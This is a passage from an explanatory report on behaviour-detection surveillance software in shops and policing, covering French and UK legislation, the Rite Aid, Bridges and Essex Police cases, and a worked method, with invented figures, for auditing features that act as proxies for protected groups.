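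A published list of events would improve on a model with no written criterion. A court could read the list, and the government would have to defend an entry such as "lingering" or "nervous behaviour". The register could show how many alerts were useful. But the bill does not require anyone to compare alerts between groups, and France tightly restricts the collection of ethnic data, so an unequal burden could easily go unnoticed.

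The ban on biometric data could also defeat the bill's purpose. Under the AI Act's definition, the movements of a shopper's arms and hands may be biometric data, which would make a gesture detector illegal. The GDPR's definition is narrower because it covers only data that can identify someone uniquely. The bill refers to the GDPR, so this is presumably the intended definition.

Midy defended the bill partly by arguing that people cannot avoid public space but can always choose not to enter a shop. For this reason, customers would get a notice at the door instead of a right to object. The argument is stronger for a jeweller's than for the only supermarket in a small town. Chatelain and colleagues proposed an amendment requiring shops to show first that less intrusive measures, such as guards, mirrors or a better layout, had not been enough, but the Assembly rejected it.

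The bill also raises a constitutional difficulty. Most of its safeguards come from the law that allowed video analysis at large events around the 2024 Olympics. The Constitutional Council upheld that law in 2023, partly because, according to Midy's own report, it covered serious threats to public order and excluded threats to property. The shop bill covers only theft. Its other safeguards might make up for this, but the Council's approval of the Olympic law does not automatically extend to the shop bill.

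The Olympic law also left out most of the cues that work as proxies. Its decree listed eight events: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, entry into a forbidden area, a person on the ground, sudden crowd movement, overcrowding and fire. None concerns clothing or nervousness. A rough sleeper might still trigger the alert for a person on the ground, as happened in London. Chatelain and colleagues report that the software sometimes mistook the pavement for a person on the ground.

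Midy tried to speed up his proposal by attaching it to a wider security law known as RIPOST, but a joint committee of the two houses removed it. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the Senate's work on the original bill has stalled. The campaign group, which opposes the technology, reports that CNIL and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, have found shop software unlawful, but that shops keep installing it.

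RIPOST extends the trial in public spaces until 2030 and allows video analysis around buildings that are permanently at particular risk, not only at events. Authorisations can last three months and can be renewed for as long as the threat continues.

A separate bill, *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (Verzelen, Médevielle and colleagues, 2026), would make the technology permanent, with authorisations of up to five years for police, fire services and transport security. Its sponsors call the technology objective and say it avoids discrimination, but like vendors who make similar claims, they offer no comparison between groups. Unlike the shop bill, this one would let developers train models on the footage. The bill went to the Senate's law committee in May 2026.

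### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law specifically for behaviour detection. Shops and police must follow data protection rules similar to the EU's, but the EU's AI Act does not apply to software used only in Britain. In 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against emotion analysis, including the analysis of gait and facial movements. It said the technology might never work well and could discriminate.

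The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities, which include police forces but not shops, to consider how their actions affect protected groups. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a force had breached this duty because it had not done enough to check whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the vendor's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. The duty also applies to behaviour detection, so a police force cannot rely solely on a vendor's assurance that the software ignores skin colour.

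In December 2025 the Home Office, the interior ministry, opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police use of face recognition and similar technologies. It proposed a new regulator and asked whether the framework should cover "inferential" software, which draws conclusions about people's emotions or behaviour from their faces and bodies. The consultation closed in February 2026.

Including inferential software in the framework would avoid the odd result that police need special permission to match a face against a list of wanted people but not to flag a stranger for walking nervously. A narrow definition could still leave gaps. A rule about emotions and behaviour might not cover a search for headscarves, and a loitering timer involves no inference unless someone treats a long stay as a sign of intent. The consultation was about law enforcement, and a framework limited to police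 would not cover the supermarkets and corner shops where much of this software runs.

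## How to audit the features a system uses

An audit of camera software usually starts by measuring how often the software makes mistakes and whether it makes more of them for one group. For loitering and similar cues, error rates miss most of the problem. At Willesden Green, for example, the 1% of alerts marked invalid were only those in which the software had misidentified the behaviour. Even if that share were the same for Black and white passengers, it would not show whether sitting on a bench for ten minutes is a good reason to approach someone, or which passengers staff approach most.

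Equal alert rates can also hide discrimination. Yeom and colleagues imagine a predictive policing model that discriminates by race. Someone "repairs" it by arbitrarily lowering the scores of some people in the disadvantaged group until the two groups' results are equal, but the other members of that group still get discriminatory scores.

Courts also need to know which feature produced an alert, so they can judge how closely that feature is tied to a protected characteristic and consider less harmful rules. An error rate doesn't help them do either. Auditors should still measure errors, because a system with sensible rules may be bad at tracking people in long coats.

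### Listing the features and what they reveal

The auditor begins by listing every feature the system uses and why the operator wants it. The list should include data that people don't usually think of as cues, such as the hour, the camera's location and the track number software uses to work out how long someone stayed. A model that takes whole images as input has no predefined list of features, so the auditor has to write down what the images show (skin, clothes, wheelchairs) and treat all of it as available to the model.

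The operator should write down each feature's purpose before seeing any results, since people can find a plausible reason for almost any feature afterwards. The US Attorney General's memorandum also recommends recording legitimate reasons for neutral criteria. If nobody can say what a feature is for, the operator can remove it without further tests.

An auditor may want to exempt a feature if there is a very good reason for the system to use it. The method of Yeom and colleagues lets the auditor exempt one input and search for proxies in the rest of the model. In a shop, slipping goods into a pocket would be a fair choice for exemption. But exempting dwell time because "thieves hang around" would assume what the audit is supposed to test.

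Next, the auditor measures each feature's proxy capacity. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visits in three months, 2,000 by members of group A and 8,000 by members of group B. If 12% of group A's visits include more than ten minutes in a marked zone, compared with 4% of group B's, group A makes 20% of all visits but 43% of the long ones, so a long stay is a weak but real sign of membership in group A.

Sharma recommends looking for the most revealing value or range of a feature, but warns that this can produce false alarms. If the auditor divides dwell time into slices that each contain one visit, some slices will consist entirely of group A. The auditor therefore needs enough visits in each slice and a margin of error that accounts for the number of slices checked.

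The auditor must also decide how much capacity is too much. Sharma suggests comparing features with ones that reviewers have already accepted. Lenders, for example, generally accept credit scores even though these differ between racial groups, and many lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Camera operators have no comparable set of accepted features, so an auditor should publish the limit and the reasons for it.

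### Taking dwell time out

High capacity does not show that the system relies on what the feature reveals. To find out, the auditor runs the system twice on the same recordings, once as normal and once without dwell time, and compares the alerts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| **With dwell time** | | |
| Alerts | 160 (8% of visits) | 240 (3%) |
| Thefts found | 8 | 24 |
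| Hit rate | 5% | 10% |
| **Without dwell time** | | |
| Alerts | 70 (3.5% of visits) | 210 (2.6%) |
| Thefts found | 7 | 21 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 10% |

When the system uses dwell time, a visit by a member of group A is 2.7 times as likely to trigger an alert as a visit by a member of group B. Without dwell time, the ratio falls to 1.3. The shop also gets 120 fewer alerts and detects four fewer thefts, so using dwell time adds 29 false alerts for each extra theft detected.

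If removing dwell time only removes alerts, the feature produced 90 extra alerts for group A, which uncovered one theft, and 30 for group B, which uncovered three. Dwell time worked as well as the system's other features for group B but was nearly useless for group A, perhaps because many of group A's members wait in the shop for a bus. The shop can't respond by measuring dwell time only for group B, since that would be direct discrimination.

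A gap as wide as that between alert rates of 8% and 3% would almost never arise by chance in 10,000 independent visits. The gap between hit rates of 5% and 10% is much less certain because it is based on only 32 thefts. Visits are also not fully independent. Forty regular customers might account for all of group A's 160 alerts, so the auditor should count people as well as visits if the records allow it.

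Taking out a feature is easy when people wrote the rule. With a trained model, the auditor can retrain it without the feature, but the new model may rely more heavily on some other proxy. The alternative is to leave the model alone and swap values between people. Datta and colleagues measure influence in this way:

Influence of P = Pr[ Ŷ(X) ≠ Ŷ′(X, P(X′)) ]

The influence of P, the part of the model under test, is the probability that the model's result for one visitor changes when P's output is replaced with its output for another visitor chosen at random. X stands for the first visitor's features and X′ for the second's. Ŷ(X) is the normal result, and Ŷ′ is the result after the swap.

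This figure can look reassuringly low in surveillance because alerts are rare. In the invented shop, removing dwell time changes the result of only 1.2% of visits but eliminates more than half of group A's alerts. An auditor should therefore report the effect on each group's alerts as well as on all visits. Swapping can also create impossible visitors, such as someone who spent 15 minutes at a shelf during a two-minute visit, and the model's output for such a visitor means little.

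### What hit rates can hide

In the table, group A's hit rate is half of group B's. It is tempting to conclude that the software flags members of group A on weaker evidence, but the same figures can arise when it holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose that the software knows each visitor's true risk of stealing and flags anyone whose risk is at least 4%:

| Visitor's risk | Group A alerts | Group A thefts | Group B alerts | Group B thefts |
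|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 150 | 6 | 150 | 6 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| Total | 160 | 8 | 240 | 24 |

The hit rates are again 5% and 10%. Group B's is higher only because more of the people flagged in that group are far above the threshold. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. A hit rate is an average over everyone the software flags, but the software's threshold shows only among people who barely qualify for an alert.

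Equal hit rates can hide the use of a lower risk threshold for one group. Without dwell time, both groups have a hit rate of 10%. That would also happen if all 210 of group B's alerts concerned people with a 10% risk, while half of group A's 70 alerts concerned people with a 16% risk and the other half concerned people with a 4% risk. The software would then be flagging members of group A at a risk of 4%, but members of group B only at 10%.

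An auditor can get closer to the margin by examining alerts that scored just above the threshold. This is easier with software than with police officers, who don't record a score before each stop. The method still depends on a given score meaning the same risk in both groups, which is part of what the auditor wants to find out.

Removing a feature shows which alerts depended on it. In group A, only one of those 90 alerts led to a theft. If each of the 90 people had a 4% risk, the shop would expect between three and four thefts, but there would still be about a one in eight chance of finding one or none. Three months of data are therefore too little to show that the software treated group A more harshly at the margin. They are better evidence that dwell time is a poor way to find thieves, since it found only four in 120 alerts.

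Neither calculation includes thefts that triggered no alert. Suppose people steal on 1% of visits in both groups, which makes 20 thefts by group A and 80 by group B. The full system then catches 40% of group A's thefts and 30% of group B's. If the true numbers are instead 10 and 120, the system catches 80% and 20%, even though the alert log is the same.

To estimate the undetected thefts, reviewers have to watch a random sample of visits without alerts. In the first case, group A has 12 undetected thefts in 1,840 such visits, so a reviewer who watches 300 of them should expect to see about two. The reviewers should watch a mixture of visits with and without alerts and not know which is which, because people told that the software found something suspicious are more likely to see it. They may still miss concealed thefts, or watch one group more suspiciously than the other. Staged thefts avoid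 that uncertainty because the auditor knows how many there were, but they show only how well the system finds the kinds of theft the actors perform.

### Looking for a less harmful substitute

Sharma describes adjusting a feature instead of removing it, and gives the length of a borrower's credit history as an example. It helps to predict repayment, but a very long history reveals that someone is old. A lender could cap the longest values, so that the model still distinguishes two years from eight but not 30 years from 50. A shop could cap dwell time at five minutes. The software would still distinguish someone who grabs an item from someone who studies the shelf, but a person waiting for a bus would score no higher than a slow shopper.

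Another option is to count a long stay only if the software also detects a hand going from the shelf to a pocket. Suppose that, with this change, the invented shop's system produces 80 alerts and finds eight thefts in group A, and produces 225 alerts and finds 23 thefts in group B. It finds one fewer theft than the full system and produces 95 fewer alerts. A shop that kept the original rule despite this result would struggle to persuade a British or EU court that nothing less harmful would have worked.

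An auditor who tries 20 versions on the same recordings will probably find one that looks good by luck. The shop should test the chosen version on new footage before relying on it, and check whether the substitute harms a different group. Requiring a hand movement may help people who walk slowly but not someone who keeps an insulin pump in a pocket.

Users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, had been posting warnings about "suspicious" people that gave little detail except that the person was Black. In 2016 the company redesigned the form for these posts. The new form asked what the person was doing, and users who mentioned race also had to give other details, such as hair, clothing or shoes. Nextdoor reported that posts it classed as racial profiling fell by about 75% in its tests.

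The figure comes from the company and measures how people worded their posts. Some users may have become less suspicious, while others may have learned how to fill in the form. A report about a Black man in a hooded top and trainers would pass the form, although those clothes add little evidence of a crime. The question about conduct is more useful for a camera operator. A shop could require staff to record what a person did before staff approached them, and the records would then at least show when the person had only stood there.

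### Finding out who belongs to which group

All of these comparisons require knowing which visitors belong to which group. American lenders rarely ask applicants about race and usually estimate it from surnames and addresses, but a shop has neither for most visitors. It can instead ask volunteers which group they belong to, pay people to guess from the footage, or use census figures for the surrounding area.

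When reviewers guess which group people belong to, their errors usually make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose that reviewers put 10% of the invented shop's visitors in the wrong group, and that this error rate is the same for visitors who triggered an alert and those who didn't. The auditor would calculate alert rates of 6.5% for group A and 3.1% for group B, when the true rates are 8% and 3%. Sharma recommends lowering the limit for proxy capacity to allow for this effect. Reviewers also guess some characteristics, such as sex, much more accurately than others, such as disability.

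Even for an anti-discrimination test, an EU company needs a specific exception to use sensitive data under the GDPR. The AI Act provides one. The maker of a high-risk system may process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions:

- Other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be good enough.
- The company limits reuse of the data and controls who can see them.
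- The company does not pass the data to others.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends.
- The company records why it needed them.

As adopted in 2024, the rule covered only makers of high-risk systems, not the shops that use them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to operators and to other AI systems. The ban on passing data to others may also complicate outside audits, since the auditor would need to work within the maker's own systems.

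British law allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, as long as they don't use the data to make decisions about particular people. US law has no general ban on collecting such data, although some states restrict biometric data.

Testing with volunteers who give explicit consent avoids much of the legal difficulty. It can show whether the system responds equally when members of different groups do the same thing. This would reveal a model that scores headscarves, but a loitering timer would pass, because volunteers from every group who wait ten minutes would trigger an alert. The timer's disparity arises because members of one group wait more often, and only figures on real visitors can show that. An anonymous exit survey can estimate how many visits each group makes without adding anyone's ethnicity to the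 video.

### Rite Aid

Regulators and courts have dealt mostly with tests of face recognition, but several of their demands would also suit behaviour detection. According to a complaint that the FTC (2023) filed in federal court, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to find people it suspected of shoplifting. The chain had not asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software, and the contract disclaimed responsibility for its accuracy. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

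Simple checks would have revealed serious errors. In five days, one person's picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, and staff asked customers to leave because of some of these alerts. In another case, staff called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

The FTC compared racial groups without knowing any customer's race. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Shops in the second kind of area were therefore about six times as likely to have the system. Rite Aid had prioritised "urban" areas and shops along public transport routes, and never checked how these neutral criteria affected racial minorities. Alerts in mostly Black or Asian areas were also more likely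 to have low confidence scores. Area figures can't show who triggered a particular alert, but any chain can easily do the same calculation before installing cameras.

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans it from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The order also covers other systems that analyse people's bodies, including their gait and gestures. Before using such a system, Rite Aid must test it in realistic conditions on people who have agreed to take part, and repeat the test every year. It must measure whether errors vary by race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age or disability, and record what staff do after each alert. If it cannot fix a serious risk quickly, it must stop using the system.

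The Rite Aid order requires testing for outputs that are "false, misleading, or incorrect", which is a good model for auditing a gesture detector but less suited to a loitering timer. An alert that someone spent ten minutes at a shelf is usually true. Calling that person suspicious is arguably misleading, but a company that tests only whether its timer works will find very few errors. The order also requires Rite Aid to consider where it installs a system and who lives nearby, which would reveal more.

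### Bridges and the missing passers-by

British police forces have a duty to check for bias even when nobody has shown that there is any. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal examined one officer's figures, which South Wales Police had used to defend its face recognition. The software had produced 290 alerts, 82 correct and 208 wrong. White people made up 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the wrong ones, and the officer concluded that he had seen no racial bias.

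That left only about five alerts for everyone else, and the officer did not know how many people of each race had passed the cameras. If 98% of those who passed were white, the alerts were spread roughly evenly. If 99.5% were white, other people were more than three times as likely as white people to trigger an alert. The police had deleted the data on everyone who triggered no alert to protect their privacy. The court accepted that this made the missing figure impossible to obtain, but held that the force had to find another way to test the software.

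The force also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges answered that people make mistakes too, and that this check gave the force no information about whether its software was biased. They disagreed that a trial of the software needs less scrutiny, and said that getting relevant information matters even more before or during one. They did not find that the software was biased.

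Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcome the decision as guidance on whether the government or the person affected has to test an algorithm. Placing the burden on the government makes sense, because a passer-by has neither the software nor the data.

### Essex

Essex Police at first relied largely on test results from Corsight, the Israeli company that supplied its face recognition software, though it also ran its own tests with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. It later commissioned the University of Cambridge to send 188 actors past the force's cameras in Chelmsford. The researchers knew which actors were on the watchlist, so they could count the people the software missed, who do not appear in an alert log.

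Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at the force's usual setting, the software recognised 50.7% of the people on the list. It recognised Black participants more often than white ones, by about ten percentage points. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that a wanted person was more likely to be identified if they were Black. Higher accuracy for one group can therefore be a disparity, as it would be if a theft detector caught a larger share of one group's thieves.

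The National Physical Laboratory tested the same software on footage from earlier police operations in London and Wales. The software recognised 89% of people on a list of 18,000, including 94% of Black men and 86% of white men. The laboratory did not consider this difference statistically significant, which means that chance could explain it, not that the difference is zero. The gap of eight points is close to the ten-point gap in the Cambridge study, so the two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Overall accuracy was 51% in the Cambridge study and 89% in the laboratory's, which shows how much a result can depend on the conditions of the test.

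The studies are less clear about people the software wrongly identified. Cambridge's test had only six, four of them Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. If the errors were random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Essex Police (2026) nevertheless told the public that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. Six cases are too few to show whether the software wrongly identifies Black people more often, but they are a reason to run a larger test.

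The force stopped using the software on 26 August 2025. Its *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) links the pause to three false alerts in nine days and to the Cambridge results. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the data protection regulator, the ICO, mentioned it in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). By then the supplier had altered the algorithm, and the force had changed its settings and was planning to resume using the software.

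Essex Police now intends to review its alerts every quarter by age, gender and ethnicity, which could reveal differences in what officers do after an alert. But if the review covers only people who triggered alerts, it will have the same gap as the figures in *Bridges*. The force would also need to repeat the test with actors, because the 2025 results are for an older version of the software.

### Unannounced checks

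An operator can pass an audit and then use its cameras for something else. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a system to catch this, proposed by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan. Before a city's software releases any result, the operator has to declare which cameras it used, for what period and why. An independent body checks the declaration against the law and records it in a log that the operator can't alter. That body never sees the footage, so it would approve a false declaration that the police are looking for a missing child. Inspectors therefore make unannounced checks that compare some declarations with what the operator released.

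Fujii wants the expected penalty for cheating to exceed the expected benefit, but sets no fixed number of inspections. Suppose a false declaration is worth €1,000 to an operator and inspectors check one declaration in 50. The fine would have to be more than €50,000. If inspectors recognise only half of the false declarations they check, it would have to be more than €100,000.

Spot checks could catch a police force that claims to be looking for a described suspect but searches for everyone in a headscarf, though not one that openly declares a discriminatory rule that the city allows. Fujii's system does not check whether the rules are fair, and Zorz notes that it may faithfully enforce discriminatory ones. Spot checks are therefore useful only after someone has audited the features in the rules. An operator could also bypass the log or gain influence over the body that keeps it.

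### Objections to auditing

The work can be expensive for a small shop. Watching 400 one-minute clips of alerts takes less than seven hours, but watching 600 ordinary visits of ten minutes each takes 100 hours. Vendors could do the tests that don't depend on the shop, such as checking whether loose coats cause errors in the pose model, and spread the cost over thousands of customers. Each shop would still need to measure its own alert rates, because the people who wait by the door differ from town to town. A corner shop that can't afford this could switch off some features, such as a loitering rule, so that it has fewer to audit.

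Vendors often refuse to disclose how their models work, partly to protect them from competitors and thieves. *Bridges* established that this does not excuse a police force. Buyers can require disclosure in their contracts, and the FTC requires Rite Aid to make its suppliers hand over whatever it needs for its assessments. An outsider can also learn a lot by changing inputs and watching the alerts. But some proxies are visible only to someone who can examine the program itself, as the example of the bank that hid its use of race showed. A confidential inspection would allow this without making the details public.

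An audit can create the sensitive records that privacy law tries to prevent. A shop that labels its visitors by race to test its software could later use the labels to follow them. The shop can reduce this risk by labelling a small sample, having people who don't run the system do the labelling, and keeping only the totals. Deleting everything immediately, as South Wales Police did, protects the privacy of people who pass the cameras but makes discrimination against them harder to find. For a trial lasting a few weeks, a small, temporary sample seems better.

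An audit may also make a system look acceptable without settling whether anyone should use it. EFF argues that a shop that scans everyone at the door assumes they are all guilty. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, says that face recognition for general surveillance has no place in a democracy. Better accuracy would not answer either objection. Certificates can have the same effect as audits. In March 2025, Corsight's software received one for meeting an international standard on managing AI, five months before Essex Police stopped using the software.

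The objection is a good reason to decide first whether the surveillance is justified and to give auditors the power to recommend switching it off, but it is a weaker reason not to audit systems that are already running. Without the test, the hypothetical shop could keep saying that its timer was accurate while 116 innocent visits triggered alerts every three months.
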